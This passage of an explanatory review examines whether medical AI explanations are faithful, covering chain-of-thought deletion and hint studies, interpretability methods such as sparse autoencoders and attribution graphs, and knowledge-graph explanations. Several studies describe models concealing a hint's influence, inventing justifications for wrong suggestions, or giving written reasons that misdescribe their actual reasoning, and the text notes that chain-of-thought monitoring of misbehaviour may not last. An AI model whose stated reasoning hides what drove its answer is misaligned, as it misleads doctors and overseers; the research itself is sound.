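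Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with two further tests. In the first, they altered the written reasoning, for example by cutting off the second half, deleting a step or changing a number, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. In the second, they asked nine of the open models to answer without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did just as well.

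Neither test conclusively shows whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached the diagnosis. A model given half a reasoning chain still has the full question and can rewrite the missing half, so the first test mainly shows that models can recover from damaged reasoning. In the second test, three models scored more than 10 points lower when they wrote out their reasoning, so the reasoning probably did influence their answers.

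Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They call reasoning unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a doctor check whether an answer makes medical sense.

The 11 open models are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion weights each. For the other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers saved only the answers after each edit, so they could not check whether the reasoning reflected the change. The figure of 72.9 per cent therefore doesn't cover any large commercial model.

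### Five reasons for one newborn's diagnosis

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. They then removed one concept at a time from each question and asked it again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the heart, the palate and the parathyroid glands, and chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts:

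| Concept | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|
| Unusual physical features (jaw and palate) | Same answer |
| Heart defect | Different answer |
| Mother's substance use | Same answer |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different answer |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different answer |

Three of the five concepts mattered, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two after-the-fact rationalisations. But two of the three that mattered, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are the model's own conclusions. The published case mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed to test them. Of the three concepts that came from the case, only the heart defect mattered.

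There is also a medical reason why removing the other two facts might not change the diagnosis. A heart defect of this type can suggest DiGeorge syndrome even without the jaw and palate findings. The mother's lithium use points towards a different option, a malformed heart valve, so removing it should, if anything, make DiGeorge syndrome more likely. A careful doctor might mention both facts but reach the same diagnosis without either.

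Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 per cent of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this difference a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

Redundant evidence offers another explanation. Suppose that appendicitis and a stomach infection are equally likely at first, and that a patient has three independent findings, each five times as common in appendicitis. (The numbers are invented.) Together the findings make the odds

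$$5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of appendicitis, a probability of 99 per cent. Without any one of them, the odds are still 25 to 1, or 96 per cent. The answer stays the same whichever finding the researcher removes, so the explanation scores 0, even though all three findings contributed equally and the model cited them accurately.

Suppose a harder case has only two findings. One is five times as common in appendicitis, and the other is three times as common in a stomach infection, so the odds are 5 to 3 for appendicitis. Removing the first finding makes the odds 1 to 3 and changes the answer, but removing the second makes them 5 to 1 and doesn't, so the explanation scores 0.5. A model whose explanations always matched its reasoning would therefore score higher on difficult cases, where it also makes more mistakes. Bolla and colleagues did find higher scores on harder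 questions. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, averaged 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

The objection also applies to Afolabi and colleagues' deletions. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a term can leave redundant cues in place, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning. A model can also have more than one way to reach an answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for the square root of 144 still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its reasoning, perhaps because it has memorised the answer. They count the deleted step as causally irrelevant. A defender of the written reasoning could reply that a step may have contributed even if the model had another way to reach the same result.

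The score can also be too high. Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. Bolla and colleagues measured this instability themselves, by having GPT-4o-mini reword each question while keeping the clinical details:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
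| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing one of the model's stated reasons did. In the newborn case, one of three rewordings changed the answer. The score does not subtract the rate at which rewording alone changes answers, so even the 23.3 per cent may overstate how many of the cited concepts the models needed.

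Instability may also explain why models in the study that gave the same answer every time scored lower than models whose answers varied. An answer that varies from run to run will often change after a concept is removed, whether or not the model used that concept. Bolla and colleagues instead read the result as a warning that a consistent answer may come from a stable shortcut.

A fairer test would compare the effect of removing cited findings with the effect of removing uncited ones. If removing cited findings changed the answer more often, the explanation would give information about the decision, even if most single removals had no effect. Removing several findings together would deal with much of the redundancy. Researchers could also measure the change in the answer's probability, since a fall from 99 to 96 per cent shows an influence that is missed by checking only whether the answer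 changes. The low figures in the two studies show that removing a cited finding often leaves the answer unchanged, although a doctor might assume that the answer depends on it. Neither study did any of these further tests, so the figures don't show that most of the cited reasons were false.

### The dispute over chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone is not a sufficient explanation. They don't want people to stop using it, and they accept that it helps with communication and with monitoring models for misbehaviour. But they ask developers who present it as an explanation to test whether it is faithful and publish the results. They argue that part of the problem is that a model does many calculations in parallel, and one line of prose can describe only some of them. In one of their examples, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle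 as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer from the model's.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) agree that a chain of thought leaves things out, but deny that this makes it unfaithful, because any explanation in ordinary language has to compress a complicated process. A chain that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but what it does mention may still have influenced the answer.

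Zaman and Srivastava tested this on general reasoning questions, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". By the usual standard, a chain is unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. At least 80 per cent of the chains from three small models were unfaithful by this standard. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each of these chains with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many of their set-ups, and 60 per cent in one, so some of the chains had evidently influenced the answers.

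Their most direct evidence comes from splitting the effect of a hint into two parts. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the reasoning the model writes for the original question and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes after seeing the hint. If $p(x, c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain, then:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

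$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the question but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays as it was but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and the new reasoning raises it to 45 per cent without the hint in the question. The indirect effect is then 35 percentage points, and the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence, even if it never mentioned the hint.

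Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models on all three sets of questions, but the direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was hidden-looking metadata that contained the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which fits the suspicion that the model took the answer from the hint and justified it afterwards.

They also had each model write many reasoning chains for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. With the other kinds of hint, more attempts hardly raised this chance for the small models. A doctor usually gets only one reply, so it helps little that another attempt might have mentioned the hint.

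These results show that a chain can influence the answer without fully explaining it. Suppose a referral letter wrongly suggests a stomach infection. A model given the letter produces reasoning that stresses the patient's vomiting, plays down the site of the pain and reaches the same diagnosis. The stated reasons may well have moved the model towards that diagnosis, and the doctor can check each of them. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the letter, she may count the model's output as independent support for it. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, the reasoning could be faithful but incomplete. By Barez and colleagues' standard, it is unfaithful because it omits a critical cause. The two teams disagree more about whether faithfulness requires completeness than about how models behave. This doctor most needs to know that the reasoning left out the letter's influence.

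Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is still a dangerous risk. They accept that a sensible explanation can help a doctor check the diagnosis against textbook knowledge, even if the model reached its answer another way. However, they warn that the doctor may trust the system too much and that the explanation could hide a systematic error.

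Written reasoning may be more faithful when a task is too hard to do without it. On an easy question, a model can recall the answer and add reasons afterwards. On a long problem, it may need the written steps to keep track of intermediate results, which makes the text part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and recommend testing faithfulness task by task. Training can also make a difference. In a study they cite, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that current methods of overseeing models work partly because the models reason in text, and that this may not last as developers build new systems.

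### From exam questions to consultations

Afolabi, Xu, Bolla and their colleagues all measured faithfulness on exam-style questions with a fixed set of answers, and none of these studies tested a live consultation. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed methods for evaluating clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the least developed area. Their search, which was not exhaustive, found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing parts of the input or reasoning, and that study also used multiple-choice questions.

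Exam questions may understate how much written reasoning matters in a consultation. They give all the facts at once and list the correct answer among the options, so a model has little need to work anything out in writing. In a consultation, a model receives the facts over many turns, so the notes that AMIE reads before each reply may influence its answer more than a few sentences of reasoning influence an exam answer.

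On the other hand, consultations naturally contain many things that can act like a planted hint. Patients arrive with their own theories, and medical records repeat old diagnoses that may be wrong. If a model adopts one of these without mentioning it, its reasoning could look like an independent assessment, as in the referral letter example.

Researchers could adapt the existing tests to recorded consultations. They could change one of the patient's answers, rerun the conversation from that point, and check whether the notes, the next question and the diagnosis change accordingly. They could also change a note but not the patient's words. If AMIE relied on its notes, and they listed the site of the pain as known when the patient had never mentioned it, AMIE would not ask where it hurts. These tests would examine the reasons behind a model's questions as well as its diagnoses, which an exam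 can't do because the model never has to ask anything.

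## Whether the inside of an end-to-end model can be read directly

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it calculates between reading a case and replying, and can alter those numbers partway through. These methods, part of a field called mechanistic interpretability, don't depend on the model's written reasoning, so they could in principle show a doctor how an end-to-end model reached a diagnosis.

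### How researchers look for concepts

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. Each layer contains a mechanism called attention, which moves information between tokens, and units called neurons, which each produce a single number.

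Many neurons each seem to respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher looking for the concept of appendicitis may not find one neuron for it. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds them:

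$$z = f_{\text{enc}}(h), \qquad h \approx Wz + b$$

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $h$ accurately while keeping nearly all the entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W$ is the pattern that the feature adds to the activations. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models whose answers change when someone rewords the question, used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which about 77 were active for each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is active, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

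A transcoder is a related network that imitates a layer's neurons. Researchers use it to trace how features in one layer raise or lower features in later layers, and they draw the result for a single prompt as an attribution graph. Although this looks like a knowledge graph, a link from a "pain" feature to an "appendicitis" feature means that the first raised the second on that prompt, whereas a knowledge graph's link between appendicitis and pain is a claim about patients. A link in an attribution graph can therefore be medically wrong even when it records the model's calculation accurately.

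In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. An attribution graph describes the stand-in model built with the transcoder, not Claude itself, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in Claude. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento".

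Researchers can also test what causes a model's answer without using an autoencoder. *PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching, a form of causal mediation analysis, which tests whether an intermediate step carries an effect from input to output. Suppose two written cases are identical except that the first patient has pain low on the right side and the second has it in the upper abdomen. A researcher runs the model on both cases, then reruns the second after replacing some of its activations with those from the first. If the answer moves towards appendicitis, those activations carried information about where the pain is.

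### The patient with preeclampsia

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a short case about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude which one other symptom to check for. Its most likely replies were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

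Although the word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, Claude activated features that respond most strongly to that word, and others that respond to the condition's symptoms or to discussions of it. In the attribution graph, features for the patient's findings fed into these preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed weakly. The preeclampsia features then increased the activation of features for further signs of the disease, including the two signs in Claude's most likely replies. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

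The team then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and Claude's most likely reply became a question about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. Redundant evidence weakens deletion experiments but not this test, because suppressing the preeclampsia features blocks the route that all the findings share.

After answering, Claude also wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. The experiment supports that explanation, so here the written reason matched at least part of its actual reason for the answer.

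Three other prompts gave less clear results. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, Claude suggested asking about neck stiffness. The graph showed features for bleeding around the brain, as a doctor would expect, but also features for meningitis, which was not particularly likely. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, meningitis features led to a question about a rash. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. It wrote an orderly argument that the answer would help distinguish heart failure from a more acute heart condition. But the features for the acute condition received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude had compared the two diagnoses.

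"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The medical prompts were all short and described textbook symptoms. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a language model can use an unstated diagnosis to choose a question, but not that it usually does.

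### Studies of medical models

Much of the work on medical models has looked for concepts without tracing a whole decision. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on medical text for Google's open Gemma 2 models. One feature responds to statements about the specificity of diagnostic tests, and its label predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.94 out of 1. In *PSF-Med*, the researchers chose to study the layer whose activity best predicted when an answer would flip. Such results show that a feature is correlated with a type of text or answer, but the model might give the same answer without the feature.

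Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, built attribution graphs for a small Gemma model and a version of it with medical training. They found that direct pattern matching and reasoning through intermediate steps ran side by side during diagnosis. The distinction matters to a doctor because pattern matching could fail on an unusual patient. But these graphs also describe transcoders rather than the original model, so the findings need to be confirmed in that model.

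Other studies did intervene on the models. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* used activation patching and removed whole layers to map where five models handle ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. It found that Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. The maps are coarse, so a doctor who wanted to check a claim about appendicitis would learn roughly which layers to search, but not what the model had learned.

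The largest of these causal studies is by Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with an expert's code for the main diagnosis, and sorted them into 17 broad groups such as circulatory or digestive disease. For each group $C$ they compared the average feature activity in notes inside and outside the group:

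$$v_C = W(\bar{z}_C - \bar{z}_{\text{other}})$$

The result, $v_C$, is a direction in the model's activations that stands for the group. To test whether the model uses it, they asked 11 open models to pick the disease group from a lettered list, then added the correct group's direction to the activations. They also added random directions of the same size for comparison. The table gives six of the models:

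| Model | Probability of correct answer | Change with correct direction | Effect beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The effects are modest in the Qwen models, and several in the Gemma family are close to zero. The largest gain was in II-Medical-8B, which initially performed about as well as a program that always names the same common group. When three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, adding the right direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred cases, while adding a wrong one made their answers worse.

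A concept can also be readable in a layer where changing it hardly affects the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the disease group was about equally easy to detect in most layers, but interventions in the most sensitive layers shifted the answer more than ten times as much as interventions elsewhere. A tool that only detects concepts could therefore mislead a doctor about what drove the diagnosis.

The test was also easier than a consultation because the discharge summaries stated the diagnosis, so the models didn't have to infer it as Claude did with preeclampsia. Some of the answer options were faulty, such as one that paired circulatory diseases with the code range for respiratory diseases, which may have confused the models. A group as broad as "digestive disease" also doesn't distinguish appendicitis from a stomach infection.

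A model's mistakes can be hard to correct even when we know it holds the right information. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), the models' activations contained enough information to identify clinical hazards almost perfectly, but their replies did worse by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers tested four interventions. Only one corrected more errors than it introduced, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. An alarm based on the activations might still be useful in a clinic, even if nobody can yet use them to correct the replies.

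Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) looked inside MedGemma-27B for the cause of a known tendency to accept a user's wrong hint and invent a medical justification for it. They found that this bias was widely distributed and took many forms, which suggests that developers can't remove it by switching off one feature.

Jiang and colleagues, who revised their review of clinical reasoning tests in October 2026, found no clinical work that performed causal mediation on internal representations or measured how far a model's internal reasoning diverged from its written reasoning. The first part of that finding is too strong as a description of the field, because the work on knowledge maps used activation patching, a form of causal mediation. Only one reviewer had screened the sources, and the team kept no complete record of its searches. The gap in measuring divergence remains, because none of the studies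 of medical models described here traced a patient's findings through an internal diagnosis to the reply and compared that route with the model's written reasons over a large set of cases.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers who use autoencoders or transcoders study an imperfect copy of the model. They would not need the copy if they could read the model's neurons directly, and several publications from 2026 suggest that they often can. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

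In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated jobs, and that many of these neurons began with one job and gained related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which is related to the original letters but doesn't contain them. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves and estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

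*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper, gives firmer measurements from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, and a doctor would need to know whether a neuron responds to appendicitis or to abdominal pain in general.

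Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic, 2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. In about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model has the same effect in two unrelated contexts. It promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

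If this holds for medical facts, a developer might be able to see what a model associates with tetracycline, but would still have no single entry to correct. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that, in cybersecurity, most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

The number of neurons is a further obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if a person can understand individual neurons, the combination that produces a diagnosis may be too large to follow. None of these findings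 comes from a test on medical diagnosis, so they are a reason to try the methods there but don't show that the methods will work.

### What a clinic would still need

A doctor needs an explanation for each patient, and attribution graphs, which give satisfying insight for a quarter of short prompts, can't be relied on to provide one. The graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model connected one part of the case with another. Explaining those connections would be harder in a consultation, because the relevant facts may be many turns apart.

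The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, using software that they say takes time to learn, and each graph covers a single token, such as the word "neck" in the case of the patient with the sudden headache. AI agents can now do some of the labelling, and newer methods may give people less to read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Such a list could show a doctor that preeclampsia was among those concepts before the model mentioned it, but she would still need an intervention on the model to know whether the concept affected the question.

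All these methods require access to the model's internals. Anthropic could study Claude because it owns the weights, and most of the medical studies used small open models. A hospital that used AMIE would need Google to run the analysis or give someone else access. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the neuron methods work on commercial models with unpublished designs. The analysis may also need repeating whenever the developer changes the model, as Google did halfway through the Boston study.

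Finally, the field has no agreed standard for when an explanation is good enough. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did part of this with their random directions.

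A standard for clinics would also have to cover what the explanation omits. Suppressing the preeclampsia features showed that they shaped Claude's question, but it didn't rule out other influences. If a referral letter had contained a wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis could have affected the question through an error node or through features that the researchers had pruned from the graph as unimportant.

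## Whether a graph-based explanation shows how the diagnosis was reached

A knowledge-grounded system can show a doctor the links that support its suggestion, such as a path from pain in the lower right abdomen to appendicitis. The doctor can read the path without examining a neural network, and can check each link in a textbook. But a link can be true of appendicitis and still have had no effect on this patient's diagnosis. Researchers can test whether it had an effect by changing the links and running the system again, which is also how they test a language model's written reasoning.

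### From the patient's words to a path

Suppose a patient says their belly feels weird and is "sore down here". The system has to match these words to a node in the graph. If it picks the node for general abdominal pain, the links it shows will all be correct, but for a vaguer complaint than the patient's. The doctor can see which node the system chose but not why, because the system usually makes the match with a language model or a similarity score.

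Much of a patient's record can drop out when its codes are matched to a graph. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit and predicts whether the patient will have a given disease at the next visit. (This is not the Wang who led the work on traditional Chinese medicine.) A program matched the codes to nodes in PrimeKG by exact name or similar wording, and GPT-4o confirmed, corrected or rejected each match. Only 1,513 of the 7,423 codes ended up with a node. The prediction model still receives all of a patient's codes, so it can base its answer on codes that have no node, and no path will start from those codes.

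The system must then choose which part of the graph to use. For each of ten diseases, GPT-4o picked the eight most relevant codes, a program found the shortest paths from these codes to the disease, and GPT-4o kept up to five paths. The system therefore uses the same paths for every patient it assesses for pneumonia, and only the list of relevant codes present differs between patients. The paths may explain why a finding matters in pneumonia, but they can't explain why the model predicts the disease in one patient and not in another. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the selection may discard medically valid paths.

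### When a text model and a graph share the decision

In KR-DS, the graph supplies only one of the three terms in the sum that picks an action, so the other two can outweigh it. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested a related design on general-knowledge questions. One neural network reads the question, another reads a piece of a graph, and a final network combines their outputs to score each possible answer:

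$$\text{score} = f(h_{\text{text}}, h_{\text{graph}})$$

Developers took the explanation from the graph network alone, by showing the path to which it had given the most weight.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained such models on a graph of everyday facts, froze them, and then altered every link in the graph. They swapped the labels of pairs of links, replaced each label with the least plausible one, redirected links to unrelated nodes, or deleted all but ten links. They also trained a program to choose new labels that made as little sense as possible while keeping the model's accuracy high. These are the results for one model, MHGRN, on two sets of questions:

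| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible labels | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Links redirected | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Labels chosen by the trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph network's output replaced with zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| Separate model with no graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |

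On OpenBookQA, no alteration of the graph lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Even with zeros in place of the graph network's output, the model kept 4.4 points of its 6-point advantage over the model with no graph. Most of that advantage therefore didn't depend on anything the graph supplied when the model answered. A path from this model could look like a reason for an answer that the model would have given with almost no graph.

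The CommonsenseQA results are less damaging. The four simple alterations removed the whole advantage, so the model did rely on its graph. But the trained program preserved just over half of the advantage with labels that made little sense to a reader. For a question about someone who chose not to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal, the program replaced a path in which "handwritten" is the opposite of "print" with one in which "print" does not desire "handwritten". The program searched for labels that would keep accuracy high, so its result shows that such labels can preserve some of the advantage, but not that ordinary mistakes in a graph would.

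Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and 0.1 for being relevant to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, but the low scores suggest that these paths were often implausible as explanations too.

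A second experiment swapped whole pieces of the graph between questions. In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) found that the QA-GNN model scored 70.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA with the right pieces and 69.7 per cent with irrelevant ones. Because they retrained the model for each condition, this shows that it could do without the right facts, but not that a model trained on the right facts ignored them. The graph mattered much more when they stopped the text network from learning the task and from contributing directly to the final score. Accuracy was then 30.5 per cent with the right pieces and 19.5 per cent, about the level of guessing, with irrelevant ones. These changes made the explanations more faithful but the model much worse at answering questions.

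Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, tried to avoid this loss. They first measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without its text network:

$$F = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer}}{\text{all questions}}$$

On CommonsenseQA, three models scored between 40 and 51 per cent, so the graph network by itself often disagreed with the decision it was supposed to explain. Zhai and Zubiaga then trained the models with an added penalty:

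$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, D(P_{\text{full}}, P_{\text{graph}})$$

$L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. $D$ measures how far the probabilities from the full model differ from those of the version without the text network, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference. After training, agreement rose to at least 95 per cent. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA hardly changed. On OpenBookQA, it rose by about 10 points for two models and fell by 0.8 points for the third.

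This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. However, two models can agree on every answer for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of the explanation based on race. Zhai and Zubiaga cite research in which a program that only counted the types of links did about as well as a complex graph network. A network that works by counting could agree perfectly with the full model, even though the path it shows suggests that it followed the meaning of the links. Zhai and Zubiaga therefore also removed nodes in order of the weight the graph network gave them. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed nodes at random, so the weights carried some information about which nodes mattered.

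### Whether language models use the facts they receive

Most current hybrids have no separate graph network. They turn links into sentences and give them to a language model, which can use them, ignore them or answer from parametric knowledge. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 general-knowledge questions. Each question came either with its own piece of a graph or with one that belonged to another question. One instruction told the models to use only the facts provided, and the other allowed them to add their own knowledge. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one:

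| Facts supplied | "Use only these facts" | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| From the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The models clearly used the graph, since under the strict instruction they could answer almost nothing without the right facts. But when they were given an irrelevant graph and allowed to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on the questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Their answers also didn't indicate that the facts were wrong. A system that displayed the supplied links as its explanation would then show a correct answer next to an unrelated graph.

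Canedo also reports "evidence faithfulness", the share of cited links that appear in the supplied graph. It was about 0.9 for most of the tests with the right facts. A high score means that the model didn't invent its citations, so a doctor can look them up, but the model may have remembered the answer and found a matching link afterwards. A stricter test would supply a believable but false link about something the model already knows, and check whether the answer follows the link or the model's own knowledge. The wrong graphs in this study came from unrelated questions, so they rarely created that conflict.

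The benefit of a graph for medical facts similarly depends on whether the model already knows them. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) found no clear gain from a graph of public medical facts, with differences of at most 5.5 percentage points. With invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned in training, the graph raised accuracy by about 77 percentage points. One exception among the real facts was the new drug pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats. A model without the graph identified the cancer once in 12 attempts, while a direct lookup in the graph gave the correct answer.

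For the patient with belly pain, a link between appendicitis and right-sided pain is probably a citation for a fact the model had already learned. A link about a newly approved drug is more likely to have changed the answer. The textbook graph of Won and colleagues is an exception, since it did improve their language model's diagnoses. A graph can help identify which diseases to consider, even if the model has already learned each fact about them.

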